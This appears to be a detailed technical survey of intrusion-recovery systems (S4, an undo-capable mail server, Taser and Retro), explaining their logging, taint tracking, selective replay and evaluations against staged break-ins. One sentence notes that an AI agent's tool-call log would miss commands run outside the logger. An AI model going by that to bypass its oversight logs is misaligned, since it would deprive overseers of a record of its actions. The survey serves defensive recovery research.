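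Space is still limited in these designs. *RSSD* (2022) describes ransomware that fills a drive to force garbage collection and so destroy the old versions. Erasing the oldest data first, as in LAST, does not prevent this by itself. Timelock Drive would keep the locked versions, but nobody could save anything new once every block was locked. RSSD sends old versions to remote storage, which gives more room but makes recovery depend on a network connection and a second system.

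### Choosing which version to restore

Suppose a colleague added a price for envelopes to `prices` on Thursday. Copying Tuesday's version forward corrects the price of paper but removes the price of envelopes. S4 has every version of the file, but it cannot distinguish Tuesday's malicious change from Thursday's legitimate one. Timelock Drive's recovery program discards everything saved after the time investigators give for the intrusion, without trying to separate malicious changes from legitimate ones. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) points out that the same loss can occur when someone restores an AI agent's files from versions stored beyond the agent's reach.

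S4's audit log helps a little, because it can show which machine and account made each change. But if an intruder uses Alice's password, the log records the intruder's changes as hers, and a drive attached directly to one computer receives no user names. Strunk and colleagues suggest checking important files by hand, since checking everything would take too long. They also suggest tools that can parse particular file formats and could, for example, remove a malicious macro from a document while keeping the text its owner had written since.

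The log can also help identify other files the attack may have affected, for example by showing that the server read `prices` just before it wrote `invoice-A`. But many of these links would be false dependencies, because a busy server reads many files at about the same time and S4 has no record of which program requested each one. The log can also miss real links. If `prices` is already in the server's memory, Alice's program can use the false price without sending S4 a read request, and the log will not connect her invoice to the attack.

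Strunk and colleagues propose that the host add the name and number of the program to each request. This would make the log more useful, but an intruder who controlled the host could falsify those details. Taser, which selects the file operations to keep, has the same weakness because it records them inside the operating system.

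## Rewinding and replaying an e-mail server

A system can recover the work lost by restoring an old version if it records users' requests and has the repaired server carry them out again. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail server that works this way. It was designed mainly to recover from mistakes by operators, the people who run a server. Studies of the time attributed roughly 20% to 50% of outages to such mistakes. Brown and Patterson thought the same method could "perhaps" also remove the damage done by a hacker or a virus.

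The method has three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The storage returns everything on the server's disk to an earlier time, including the operating system, the mail program and the mailboxes.
2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the cause of the problem. The operator may change anything, and can even install a different mail program.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats the users' requests since that time on the repaired server.

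Rewinding restores old disk contents, so it works even if nobody knows what the fault damaged. Replay has to repeat the original requests, because copying the later disk contents back would also bring back the damage and overwrite the repair.

### Recording requests as verbs

A proxy program between the mail server and its users receives each request first. It turns the request into a verb, a record of what the user or sender wanted and the details needed to repeat it. The verbs, kept in order, form the action history.

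The prototype has 13 verbs. Deliver covers incoming mail and stores the whole message. The other 12 cover what users do with their mailboxes through IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail kept on a server. For example, Fetch reads a message, and Expunge permanently removes messages the user has marked as deleted. Moving a message takes several verbs, which copy it to the new folder, mark the original as deleted and expunge it. None of the 13 verbs refers to disk blocks, so a mail program that stores its data differently can still carry them out.

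The proxy records each message before the server processes it, so the log includes mail that the server then loses. A log kept inside the mail program, like Microsoft Exchange's, would probably have no record of a message that the program wrongly rejected.

A verb must also still make sense after the repair. IMAP numbers the messages in a folder, and the numbers change when messages are added or removed. If Alice deletes message 3 and the repair then restores a lost message to her inbox, number 3 may belong to a different message. The prototype therefore gives every message and folder a permanent identifier and uses these identifiers in the log.

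The log must also record requests in the right order. Swapping two deliveries is harmless, but swapping a delivery and a Fetch from the inbox can change what the user sees. If a request arrives while another is still running and their order could matter, the system holds the new one until the first has finished.

The system does not log a request if the server refuses it while the user is waiting for an answer. A user who learns that a folder name is illegal will probably choose another, so creating the first folder during replay would make no sense, even if the repaired server would accept the name.

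### A filter that loses mail

Suppose the small firm's operator installs a spam filter at 09:00 with its two lists swapped, so that it discards mail from customers and lets advertising through. At 11:00 a customer phones to ask about an unanswered order. The operator rewinds the server to 08:59, reinstalls the filter with the lists corrected, and starts the replay.

| Time | Verb | Original result | Result in the replay |
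| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:10 | Deliver: a customer's order, to Alice | The filter discards it | It reaches Alice's inbox |
| 09:20 | Deliver: an advert for toner, to Alice | It reaches Alice's inbox | The filter discards it |
| 09:30 | Fetch: Alice reads the advert | She sees the text | The advert is missing, so she gets an explanation |
| 09:40 | Copy: Alice copies the advert to another folder | The copy succeeds | The copy fails, so she gets an explanation |
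| 09:50 | Expunge: Alice clears a deleted newsletter from her inbox | The newsletter disappears | The system cancels the removal and tells her |

The server never stored the order, so correcting the filter without rewinding would not have recovered it, and no backup could have contained it.

During the rewind and replay, the system holds new mail and delivers it after the replay finishes. Users can look at their mailboxes, which may be temporarily wrong, but cannot change them.

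### When users have already seen the old version

Many differences between the original run and the replay are improvements, such as the arrival of the order, and the system keeps them. It intervenes only if the replay conflicts with something a user has already seen.

To find these contradictions, the log records what each verb showed the user, usually as a hash, a short code computed from the text that takes much less space than a copy. After replaying the verb, the system compares the new output with the old record. It reports a contradiction if a message or folder that the user saw is now missing or altered, or if a user's change that originally succeeded now fails. It ignores extra messages and differences in order, which people would hardly notice once their mail program had sorted the inbox.

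The usual compensating action is to put a message in the user's mailbox with an apology, a description of the change and the reason for it. The system can do better in some cases, such as when a user saved a message to a folder that no longer exists in the repaired history. It then creates a replacement inside a folder called Lost&Found. The replacement has the old folder's permanent identifier, so later requests for that folder still work.

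Users may also have acted on what they saw. If a fault had garbled the customer's order, Alice might have taken it for junk and deleted it. After the repair the order is readable, and repeating her deletion would lose it. The log records that she read the message and then deleted it, but not why. Brown and Patterson therefore chose a rule that avoids destroying anything that might be valuable. When a Fetch gives a contradictory result during replay, the system checks every later verb whose order relative to that Fetch could matter. If such a verb would delete or overwrite something, the system normally cancels it and tells the user, who can repeat it if they still want to.

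The newsletter comes back in the example because of the same rule. The system treats an Expunge as linked to any earlier Fetch from the same folder, even though Alice removed the newsletter for a reason unrelated to the advert. The only consequence of this false dependency is that she has to delete the newsletter again.

A delay can prevent some contradictions. Suppose the filter had rejected the order instead of silently discarding it. A mail server would normally notify the sender that delivery had failed, and the sender might then phone the firm or order elsewhere. The prototype immediately sends a provisional notice that delivery has failed but the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator repairs the filter in that time, the replay delivers the order. Once the final notice has gone out, the system does not deliver the message, because the sender may already have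 acted on the notice. Four hours may be enough for a configuration mistake that someone notices the same day, but it is far too short for most intrusions, given Mandiant's median of 14 days. The deadline does not apply to mail that the server accepted and then lost, which the system can recover as far back as the log goes.

Explanations work only if people accept them, which Brown and Patterson expected because people already tolerate virus filters that replace a suspicious message with a notice. But if Alice had ordered toner from the advertiser, an explanation would not cancel her order.

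*Undo* (Brown, 2003) sets out which other services could use the method. All their output must pass through a point where the system can intercept it and match it to a request. It must also be possible to change or cancel that output for a while, unless contradictions in it don't matter. E-mail meets these conditions fairly well, but missile launch control, another of Brown's examples, clearly does not.

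### Time, storage and replay speed

Brown and Patterson tested the prototype with a standard benchmark that imitates an internet provider's mail server. For 30 minutes, it generated the traffic of 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. Recording added at least 62 milliseconds, for a delivery connection that did nothing, and at most 484 milliseconds, for a typical mail-reading session. According to Brown, sessions took 1.2 to 2.3 times as long as they did without recording. Few people would notice half a second spread over a whole session, even though the relative increase is large.

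The log grew by an estimated 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, excluding junk data added by a software bug. Copies of incoming mail made up 71% of it. A 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of history for 10,000 users, and probably more, because the estimate assumes that the server is at its busiest all day. At the same rate, a log covering Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage cases would take about 550 GB for those users. The checkpoints set a limit too, because the storage server could keep only 31, which by default reached back a month at most.

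Rewinding the server by copying the old files forward took just under ten minutes and kept the later checkpoints. The storage server's built-in restore function took only eight seconds, but it destroyed all later checkpoints, so an operator who had rewound too far could not return to a later one.

The replay ran at about 8.8 verbs a second, while the 10,000 users had produced up to 6.7 a second. With fewer users, the replay was much faster than the original run. The last column below applies the measured speeds to a two-week history, assuming peak load throughout.

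| Users | Replay speed compared with the original run | Time to replay 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 29.2 times | 11.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 12.8 times | 26 hours |
| 5,000 | 2.6 times | 5.4 days |
| 10,000 | 1.3 times | 10.8 days |

These times are overestimates because real servers have quiet hours, but a provider with 10,000 customers could still expect the replay to take days. The system spent most of the time opening a connection and logging in again for every verb, which better software could largely avoid. A more basic problem is that it replays every user's requests, including those of users the fault didn't affect. Kim considers this kind of full replay impractical for old attacks.

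The method looks more useful for operators' mistakes, which people often notice sooner. Brown surveyed operators of e-mail systems and received 68 responses. Most of the tasks and problems they reported concerned configuration, upgrades and new software, and Brown judged that undo could help with the majority. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) then tested the tool with human participants and found that it made the mail service more dependable, though parts of the tool's behaviour needed improvement.

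### An attacker who bypasses the mail interface

If an intruder steals Alice's password and deletes her messages through IMAP, the log will contain a verb for each deletion. The operator can rewind the server, remove those verbs from the log and replay the rest. As with S4's audit log, someone still has to work out which deletions were the intruder's.

Kim and colleagues object that an attacker doesn't have to use the mail interface as intended. The attacker could exploit a flaw in the IMAP software, or guess the administrator's password and log in remotely. Either method can give the attacker a command shell, which they can use to edit mailboxes on the disk or install a backdoor without creating any verbs.

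Kim and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the method cannot deal with such an attacker. Rewinding restores the whole disk, so it removes the backdoor and the edits, and the replay does not repeat them because they are not in the log. But the log does not show when the attacker opened the shell, so the operator may rewind only to a time after the attacker installed the backdoor, which would leave it in place.

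The replay can also let the attacker back in. If the attack began with an e-mail that exploited a flaw in the mail program, the log contains that e-mail as an ordinary delivery, and the replay will deliver it again. The operator must fix the flaw or remove that delivery from the log before starting the replay.

The log reveals one kind of indirect damage. If the attacker altered a message on the disk and Alice then read it, the replay shows the original text, the hashes differ, and Alice receives a notice. The notice says only that the message has changed, so if she had copied a false figure from it into a spreadsheet, she would have to find and correct that herself.

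The rewind also erases legitimate work done outside the mail interface. The prototype has no verbs for creating accounts or changing settings, and Brown notes that operators must restore their own changes by hand. On a machine that handles only mail, that might take an hour. If the firm kept its invoices on the same disk, the rewind would erase every invoice written since the chosen time, and the replay would not restore them.

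Attackers can send the proxy masses of invalid mail, which fills the log and slows a later replay. The prototype therefore has the real server check each recipient's address, and rejects malformed addresses and attempts to relay mail to other servers before they reach the log. But if a configuration mistake makes the server treat good addresses as malformed, the proxy also rejects legitimate mail, and no replay can recover it.

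A log kept by the mail program doesn't show which files a shell changed. To trace those changes, a recovery system has to record activity in the operating system, as Taser and Retro do. A log of an AI agent's tool calls would have the same gap if the agent could also run commands that bypassed the logger.

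## Taser: removing every file operation that depends on the attack

An intruder with a command shell can bypass a mail program's log, but every program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Taser, the Linux system that Goel and colleagues built, logs these calls for the whole machine. After a break-in, it uses the log to identify which file changes depended on the attack, then removes those changes and keeps the rest.

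*Design, Implementation, and Evaluation of Repairable File Service* (Zhu and Chiueh, 2003) described an earlier system with much the same goal as Taser. Its log was detailed enough to roll back any change to a file, and it had a basic way to find how far the damage had spread. *Intrusion Analysis and Recovery* (Farhadi, 2005), a thesis on Taser's repair component, comments that the earlier system did not seem to handle legitimate changes made on top of the attacker's, and so could lose useful data.

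### Recording and tracing

Taser's auditor runs inside the kernel and sends its records over a private network to a second machine, which stores them in files that programs can add to but not overwrite. The second machine also holds a snapshot of the file system taken before recording began. Taser relies on the intruder not taking over the kernel. To make a takeover harder, the researchers blocked programs from writing to the kernel's memory or loading new modules into it. With these blocks in place, they ran two kernel rootkits, which hide an intruder by altering the kernel, and both failed.

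The analyzer spreads taint among processes, files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections). It separately tracks each file's name, contents and attributes (owner and permissions).

| Taint passes from | to | when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a process | another process | the first starts the second, or sends it data or a signal |
| a process | a file | the process changes the file's name, contents or attributes |
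| a file | a process | the process runs the file, or reads its name, contents or attributes |
| a process | a socket | the process sends data |
| a socket | a process | the process receives data |

To open a file, a process also reads the name and attributes of every folder on the file's path, so a tainted folder taints any process that opens a file inside it.

The administrator gives the analyzer a symptom, such as `invoice-A`, and a cautious estimate of when the attack began. The analyzer follows dependencies backwards, much as BackTracker does, and lists possible sources. The administrator chooses the real ones, and the analyzer then follows the log forwards from them. If the firm's administrator mistakenly chose the whole web server instead of the intruder's connection, Taser would also taint what the server did for other visitors.

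### Repairing only what is tainted

The simplest repair would return to the snapshot and repeat every legitimate change made since. Taser's resolver uses a faster method called selective redo. It leaves untainted files alone, because they are already correct, and repairs the others in two ways:

- **Names and attributes.** The log holds the full result of each change, so the resolver repeats only the last legitimate one.
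- **Contents.** The log holds only what each write changed, so the resolver starts from the snapshot's copy and repeats the legitimate writes up to the first tainted one.

In Goel and colleagues' two-file example, selective redo repeats four operations instead of ten. Nobody may change the file system while this is happening. The resolver produces a script that makes the repairs in a workable order, for instance by creating a folder before the files in it. Farhadi advises against the script using the damaged machine's program libraries, because the intruder may have altered them.

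Selective redo repeats writes without running the programs that made them, so it cannot correct Alice's invoice. It also ignores operations that failed. If the intruder had stopped Carol from saving a report by making the folder read-only, the report would still be missing after the repair.

### Choosing which dependencies to ignore

To limit false dependencies, Taser offers a series of policies, each of which ignores more dependencies than the one before.

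| Policy | What it ignores | Possible conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | nothing | none |
| NoI | signals and data passed between processes | none |
| NoIA | also the reading of attributes | attributes |
| NoIAN | also the reading of names | attributes, names |
| NoIANC | also the reading of contents | attributes, names, contents |

Even NoIANC, the most optimistic policy, taints whatever a tainted process starts or writes, any process that runs a tainted file, and any process that receives data from a tainted socket. On the firm's server, NoIANC would taint neither invoice, while the other four policies would taint both.

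The Conservative policy never ran because the auditor did not capture all communication between processes (Po, 2005, *Determining Intrusion Activity for File-System Recovery*). NoI was therefore the strictest policy available, and it would miss any damage that spread only through such communication.

Taser has a white list of files that it ignores when it tracks taint. If a tainted process writes to one of these files, Taser still repairs the file, but the taint does not spread to the processes that read it. Typical entries are `/dev/null`, which discards whatever programs write to it, and log files that many programs share.

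Server programs need a different remedy because one web server process may handle hundreds of visitors, and if one of them is an intruder, everything the process does afterwards becomes tainted. Taser can divide the process's life into dependency intervals. A new interval begins when the process reads from a different visitor's connection, and the taint does not carry over. The analyzer must also distinguish servers from the helper programs they start to handle a request, because both use the same connection. Po explains that the analyzer treats a process as a server only if its parent process did not read from or write to that connection.

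The intervals are reliable only if a server carries nothing over from one visitor to the next. An intruder who took control of the server process could violate this condition, and Taser might then miss what the process did to later visitors.

### When legitimate work builds on the attacker's changes

Suppose the intruder creates a folder and Carol later saves a report in it. Under NoI, opening the folder taints Carol's editor, so Taser deletes the report along with the folder. Under NoIAN, the report counts as legitimate, which creates a replay conflict because Taser can't delete the folder without losing the report. Taser keeps the folder and adds `.nonexistent` to its name to show that no legitimate user created it.

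Taser has a rule for each combination of changes:

| The attack | A legitimate user later | Taser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| created a file | renamed it | keeps the new name |
| created a file or folder | changed it or saved something in it | keeps it, with `.nonexistent` added to the name |
| changed a file's name, contents or attributes | deleted it | brings it back, with `.removed` added to the name |
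| deleted a file | created another with the same name | keeps both, with a version number on the older one |
| changed a file's attributes | changed them again | keeps the user's setting |
| changed a file's contents | changed them again | reports the conflict for someone to resolve by hand |

Taser restores deleted files, since the user might have deleted them only because of what the attacker did to them. The e-mail server's designers were cautious about deletions for the same reason.

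File contents are the hardest case. Suppose again that a colleague added a price for envelopes to `prices` on Thursday. Under NoIAN, Taser removes the edit because the colleague's editor had read a tainted file. Under NoIANC, the edit counts as legitimate, but Taser still restores the version from before the attack because it assumes that anyone who changes a file has read it first. Someone then has to add the envelope price again by hand.

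Farhadi describes a narrower rule, under which the resolver also repeats text added to the end of a file and text written after a program has emptied the file. This would keep the envelope price if the colleague's program added a line to the end. But some editors save by emptying the file and writing everything back, and repeating that would also restore the intruder's price of 1 for paper.

### A week of attacks and mistakes

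Goel and colleagues tested Taser on a server with four vulnerable programs and a photo-album website called Gallery. For about a week, a program imitated an anonymous visitor who browsed every two seconds and five registered users who each changed their albums about every 50 minutes. The researchers staged four attacks and two administrator mistakes, and ran the recovery one day and one week after each. They determined the correct repairs by manually checking every file that had changed since the incident. They also counted what would be lost by restoring a snapshot taken just before the incident.

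The table gives the results after a week. In the policy columns, the first number is how many legitimate changes Taser reverted (false positives), and the second is how many effects it missed (false negatives).

| Scenario | Repairs needed | Lost with a snapshot | NoI | NoIAN | NoIANC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal storage | 507 | 4,154 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Content destruction | 739 | 5,338 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
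| Unhappy student | 167 | 4,617 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Compromised database | 3 | 2,557 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Software installation | 350 | 5,006 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Inexperienced administrator | 39 | 4,982 | 11 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

All three policies kept nearly all the work that a snapshot would have lost. The "illegal storage" scenario shows most clearly how they did so. The attacker edits the password file to create a new administrator account, stores 500 illegal pictures in another user's folder, and replaces that user's file-listing command with one that hides them. The victim then creates two files. Two days after the break-in, the attacker logs in again and adds two more pictures.

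One day after the attack, a snapshot would have wrongly reverted 633 operations. NoI wrongly reverted two, the victim's new files, because the victim's shell had accessed the name of the replaced command. After a week, NoI's total was seven and the snapshot's was over 4,000.

NoI did less well at first. Under NoI and NoIAN, the altered password files tainted every later login. The researchers added those files to the white list and ran the analysis again. This kept legitimate users' logins from being tainted, but it also removed the link between the attacker's two visits, so NoIAN and NoIANC missed the two pictures from the second visit. NoI found them only because the attacker's second login had also opened the new account's tainted home folder.

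The "Inexperienced administrator" scenario needed similar tuning. An attacker guesses a guest's weak password and uploads 14 pictures to Gallery, which reads one shared data file for every visitor. The researchers had to white-list that file and the data files for individual albums to bring NoI down to 11 false positives. When they then used a single interval per server process instead of a separate one for each connection, NoI's false positives after one day rose from 11 to 415, and even NoIANC had 125. The numbers would have been higher if the web server had not regularly replaced its processes.

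The table shows what Taser can do with well-chosen settings. The researchers could judge each white list against a correct answer they had worked out by hand, which an administrator dealing with a real break-in would not have.

The table also omits a loss in "compromised database". The attacker deletes some records while legitimate clients go on adding others. NoI and NoIAN restore the database files to their state before the deletion, so Taser could not recover the legitimate records written afterwards. The table shows no false positives because it counts files instead of records. Repair based on transactions could keep many of those records, and Goel and colleagues accept that recovering databases which use transactions would require the databases' own logs.

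### The cost of logging and analysis

With simulated visitors, the server made 13.3 million system calls a day. Auditing them produced 1.9 GB of logs a day and did not slow the server significantly. Under heavy load, auditing slowed compilation of a large program by 0.6% and cut a web server's output by 7.4%, and the logs grew to 8 to 11 GB a day even when compressed. Loading a day's log from the simulated-visitor test into the database took 36 minutes, so the researchers estimated that a single additional machine could handle the logs of about 40 such servers.

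Spreading taint through a day's log took four or five minutes, and a week's log took about an hour. The database accounted for about 80% of that time, and the researchers thought purpose-built storage would be much faster. Repairs took less than a minute on average. At the weekly rate, an intrusion found after 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, would need about 17 hours of analysis and 232 GB of logs. That is acceptable for a rare emergency, but a busier server would need far more time and log space.

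### Running every policy and comparing the results

No single policy was best in every scenario, so Goel and colleagues suggest running them all. Repairs common to every policy are probably correct, and the administrator checks the rest. For "illegal storage" after a week, this leaves nine items to check by hand instead of more than 4,000 changes. The nine are the seven legitimate changes that only NoI reverted and the two pictures that only NoI found.

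The comparison works only if the strictest policy misses nothing and the loosest reverts nothing by mistake. Both conditions held in the main tests, but when each server process had a single interval, the loosest policy, NoIANC, wrongly reverted 126 changes after a week. The stricter policies follow every dependency that NoIANC does, so they would revert the same 126, and the comparison would show those changes as safe to revert. It would also not show damage that every policy misses.

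The administrator must also understand the items well enough to judge them. Both of the firm's invoices would be on the list, because NoI removes them and NoIANC keeps them. The administrator would have to find out that Bob's was correct and Alice's was not. A year later, two of Taser's designers, Po and Goel, conceded with Shafique in *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* that checking whether the policies give correct results may take "significant human effort".

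### Testing a dependency by replaying a session

Shafique, Po and Goel propose testing doubtful dependencies by experiment. If an attacker has changed the password file, the system repeats each later login session with the original file. If a session behaves the same, its dependency was false. A legitimate user's session should run as before, while a session that uses the attacker's new account should fail.

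Two runs of a program are rarely identical, even with the same input. The researchers therefore first repeat each session four times with the altered file, to measure the normal variation, and then once with the original. For each run, they count the logged system calls that match the first recording (c) and those that differ (d), and calculate two ratios:

c ratio = c(test) ÷ c(min) + c(dev) ÷ c(mean)

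d ratio = d(test) ÷ d(max) − d(dev) ÷ d(mean)

Here "test" is the run with the original file, and the minimum, maximum, mean and deviation come from the four training runs. The second term in each formula allows for normal variation. A session depends on the attack if the c ratio is below 1 and the d ratio is above 1, meaning the test run matched the recording less, and differed from it more, than any training run did.

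They tried this on an attack with five sessions. Taser's default rules would have tainted all four that followed the first break-in.

| Later session | c ratio | d ratio | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate login | 1.02 | 0.93 | independent |
| Attacker's login | 0.70 | 7.87 | depends on the attack |
| Attacker's file transfer | 0.53 | 1.99 | depends on the attack |
| Legitimate file transfer | 1.02 | 0.94 | independent |

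All four results were correct, but the trial covered only one attack and two legitimate sessions, both close to the threshold of 1. The researchers did the replay by hand because the automatic version was unfinished. The test is sensitive to small differences, and in another trial a minor update to a system library made a session look suspect. Shafique and colleagues add that an attacker could make a program behave unpredictably to confuse the comparison.

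On the firm's server, the method could clear Bob's invoice of suspicion and confirm that Alice's was wrong. But it uses the replay only to classify the session, so Taser would still delete Alice's invoice. Retro, by Kim and colleagues, keeps the result of the re-run, including the corrected invoice.

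## Retro: re-running the legitimate work that the attack touched

Many programs are hard to re-run. A login session needs the user's computer at the other end of the connection, and a browser needs websites that may have changed since. Much of Retro's design is therefore meant to re-run as little as possible.

Kim and colleagues explain the design through an attack by an intruder called Eve. She breaks into a Linux machine, gets an administrator shell, and deletes the last hour of the system log to hide her tracks. She creates several ways back in, including an account named `eve` and a web script that runs any command she sends it. She uses one of these to install a bot, a program that takes orders from her over the network. To keep it running, she adds a line to the `texi2pdf` script that restarts the bot. People on the machine use this script to turn LaTeX documents into PDF files.

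Nobody notices the attack, and the administrator later adds an account for a new user, Alice (not the small firm's Alice), who logs in over the network, edits a document and converts it to PDF. Her account is now in the same password file as Eve's, and her conversion has restarted Eve's bot. Restoring the old password file would remove Eve's account but also delete Alice's.

### What Retro records

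A kernel module logs every system call that could create a dependency, along with its arguments and result. The file system also takes regular snapshots, for example once a day. Kim and colleagues call the combined record an action history graph, which is a dependency graph with enough detail to repeat the actions in it. BackTracker's graph shows that a program read the password file, but Retro's log also gives the position in the file and a hash of the data that the program received.

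Retro can return a file to any snapshot, but it can return a process only to its starting point, because saving a running program's state is difficult. It therefore has to re-run the whole program unless it can isolate a smaller piece of it.

Each kind of object or action has a repair manager, software that handles it during recovery. For an action, the manager can compare the action's current inputs with the original ones, run it again, and add dependencies that exist only in the repaired history. Suppose Eve deleted a file that a program later looked for. Once the repair restores the file, the program reads it when run again, which creates a dependency that the original run didn't have.

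### The repair loop

The administrator first traces the symptoms to the intrusion point, using a tool similar to BackTracker, and restarts the machine to clear its memory. The repair then goes through these steps:

1. Retro replaces the attack action with a harmless one. If the attack came over the network, Retro removes the data from the request, as if the intruder had connected and sent nothing. If a user ran a malicious program by accident, Retro substitutes `/bin/true`, a program that does nothing. It replaces an unwanted write with a write of zero bytes.
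2. It rolls back whatever the attack action changed to a checkpoint from before the attack.
3. It takes the earliest remaining action that read or wrote any object under repair.
4. It compares that action's inputs with the original ones. If they are equivalent and nothing the action wrote needs rebuilding, Retro skips it.
5. Otherwise, it rolls back the objects that the action uses to the right moment and runs the action again. Anything the action changes joins the objects under repair.
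6. It returns to step 3 until no actions are left.

Because the loop follows the original order, each re-run action receives the repaired results of the earlier ones. The second condition in step 4 is necessary because a snapshot may be many hours old. If Retro restores last night's version of the password file, it must repeat every legitimate write to the file since then, even those whose inputs haven't changed. It can repeat just the writes, much as Taser does, without running the programs that made them.

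The table applies the loop to Eve's attack, treating her two edits as the attack actions.

| Original action | Its inputs after the repair | What Retro does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eve adds `eve` to the password file | not needed | replaces the write with an empty one |
| Eve adds a line to `texi2pdf` | not needed | replaces the write with an empty one |
| The administrator adds Alice | the password file no longer lists `eve` | adds Alice again |
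| Alice's login looks up her account | the file is different, but her entry is the same | repeats the lookup and skips the rest of the login |
| Alice runs `texi2pdf` | the script no longer contains Eve's line | runs the script again, but not the LaTeX programs that it starts |

In practice, the administrator would probably name Eve's network connection as the intrusion point. Her shell would then never start in the repaired history, and the loop would remove everything she did through it, including changes that nobody had noticed.

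### Checking whether the inputs really changed

Most of Taser's policies taint any process that reads a tainted file. Retro instead uses an equivalence check, the comparison in step 4, to see whether the data the process received is different after the repair. If the data is the same, the repair does not spread to that process, or through it to the files it wrote and the programs that later read them.

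Kim measured the effect by repairing the same attacks with and without the checks. In one attack, an intruder had changed the administrator's password. Retro had to repair 430 processes and 274 files without the checks, but one process, two calls to library functions and four files with them. For Eve's attack, the checks reduced the number of processes Retro had to repair from 513 to 58.

The checks protect whatever Alice did with files that Eve never changed. They also protect Alice's later password change. If Alice's own entry is the same before and after the repair, Eve cannot have used that entry to influence Alice's decision to change the password, so Retro keeps the new password without reporting a conflict.

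### Recording one entry instead of the whole file

Alice's login depends on the password file, which changed when Eve's line was removed. If Retro compared whole files, it would have to run the login server, `sshd`, again from the beginning. But `sshd` and the user's computer agree on new encryption keys at the start of every session, and Alice's computer is no longer connected to do so.

Retro avoids this through refinement, recording the same object or action at several levels of detail. The login server finds Alice's account by calling a standard library function, `getpwnam`, which searches the whole password file and returns one entry. Retro logs that call's input and result separately. During the repair, it re-runs only the lookup and, because the entry is the same, doesn't re-run the rest of the login. After Eve's attack, Retro repeated such lookups for later logins and found that the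 repair had changed only Eve's own.

Refinement also works for folders. Retro records each file name in the shared folder `/tmp` as a separate object, so two programs that use different files there stay unconnected. Nearly every program uses `/tmp`, so a single record for the whole folder would link them all.

Retro cannot divide the password file the way it divides a folder. The kernel handles every access to a folder, but a program can open the password file without using the library function `getpwnam`. Retro therefore keeps the dependency on the whole file and uses the function's result only to decide where re-running can stop. Stopping there is safe only if the function affects the program through its result and in no other way. If Eve had written a malformed entry that exploited a bug in `getpwnam`, she could have taken over the login server while the function still returned the right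 answer for Alice, and Retro could have missed the damage.

Someone also has to write a manager for each function or file format that needs this treatment. For example, if Bob's invoicing program on the small firm's server read the whole of `prices`, Retro would have to re-run it unless there was a manager for price lookups.

### Supervising a program while it runs again

Alice's PDF conversion ran Eve's code, so Retro has to re-run the conversion. It uses shepherded re-execution, in which Linux's debugging interface pauses the program at each system call. Retro then compares the call with the log and can supply the recorded result if nothing relevant has changed.

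The clean version of `texi2pdf` starts the LaTeX programs with the same arguments as before, so Retro can keep their original output, including Alice's PDF, without rerunning them. The call that started the bot no longer occurs, so Retro replaces it with an empty call, and the loop then undoes the bot's changes.

A re-run program may make its calls in a different order or make new ones. Retro matches them to the log with a simple rule of thumb. A poor match leads to more re-running but, according to the Retro paper, not to an incorrect result.

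A re-run can also differ from the original run for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as timing. The conference report *9th USENIX Symposium on Operating Systems Design and Implementation (OSDI ’10)*, by Bailey, Bailis and colleagues, says that when someone asked about this after the talk on Retro, Nickolai Zeldovich, one of Retro's designers, replied that any result the original run could have produced was acceptable. That is a reasonable standard for a program, but people may already have relied on the first result.

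### Why Alice must keep her user number

Linux identifies users by number and labels each file with its owner's number. The `useradd` program picks the number when it creates an account. Suppose it gave 1001 to `eve` and then 1002 to Alice. If Retro removes `eve` and re-runs `useradd` for Alice, she gets 1001. This changes her entry in the password file, so the equivalence check on her login fails and Retro has to re-run her entire session.

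Kim and colleagues found this problem while testing the repair and solved it with a special rule for `useradd`. Retro first tries to add Alice with her original number, and runs the full program only if that fails.

The rule works for user accounts, but other programs also assign the next free number. If an intruder had created a false invoice on the small firm's server, removing it could renumber every later invoice, even though customers already had copies with the old numbers. The invoicing program would need its own rule.

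### Ten attacks and the help that each repair needed

The researchers tested Retro on ten attacks. Six came from Taser's evaluation, and the researchers designed two themselves, including Eve's. The other two came from real intruders on a machine that the researchers ran for three weeks, which accepted any password for the administrator's account. Most intruders only installed a bot or scanned for other machines to attack, so the researchers chose the two who had altered the machine in the most interesting ways.

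| Attack | Source | What a person had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program that erases traces from the logs | real intruder | nothing |
| Changed administrator password | real intruder | confirm that Retro could ignore a failed login |
| Eve's attack | designed for Retro | confirm that Eve's login need not be repeated |
| Malicious login server | designed for Retro | redo the later login sessions |
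| Illegal storage | Taser | nothing |
| Content destruction | Taser | nothing |
| Unhappy student | Taser | nothing |
| Compromised database | Taser | nothing |
| Software installation | Taser | repeat the browser session or choose to ignore it |
| Inexperienced administrator | Taser | confirm that Retro could drop the attacker's session |

Kim and colleagues report that Retro repaired the damage from all ten attacks without false positives or false negatives. They count six repairs that needed no input, two that needed a confirmation and two that required someone to redo work by hand. Their results for the individual attacks instead add up to five, three and two, and the table uses those figures.

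Retro sometimes has to ask the user how to proceed, as it did in the password attack. The new password had locked the administrator out. In the repaired history the old password still works, so the failed login would have succeeded, but the log has no record of what the administrator would have done next. The researchers had Retro ignore the login.

All the requests for help concerned network sessions. None arose because an intruder and a legitimate user had edited the same data. Kim and colleagues expect such conflicts, for example when both change the same line of the password file, and leave them to the administrator, but the tests gave little opportunity for them. In the four attacks that did not come from Taser's evaluation, the legitimate work was a short session by the administrator and Alice, with 16,239 recorded system calls. A server with dozens of users and several weeks of history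 would probably produce more conflicts.

### Retro and Taser on the same scenarios

The middle column below lists the Taser policies that made no errors in each scenario, according to Kim.

| Scenario | Taser policies without errors | How Retro repaired it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal storage | none | removed the account and the pictures, and repeated past file listings with the genuine command |
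| Content destruction | NoI, NoIAN | restored the files and sent the user a corrected record of the session |
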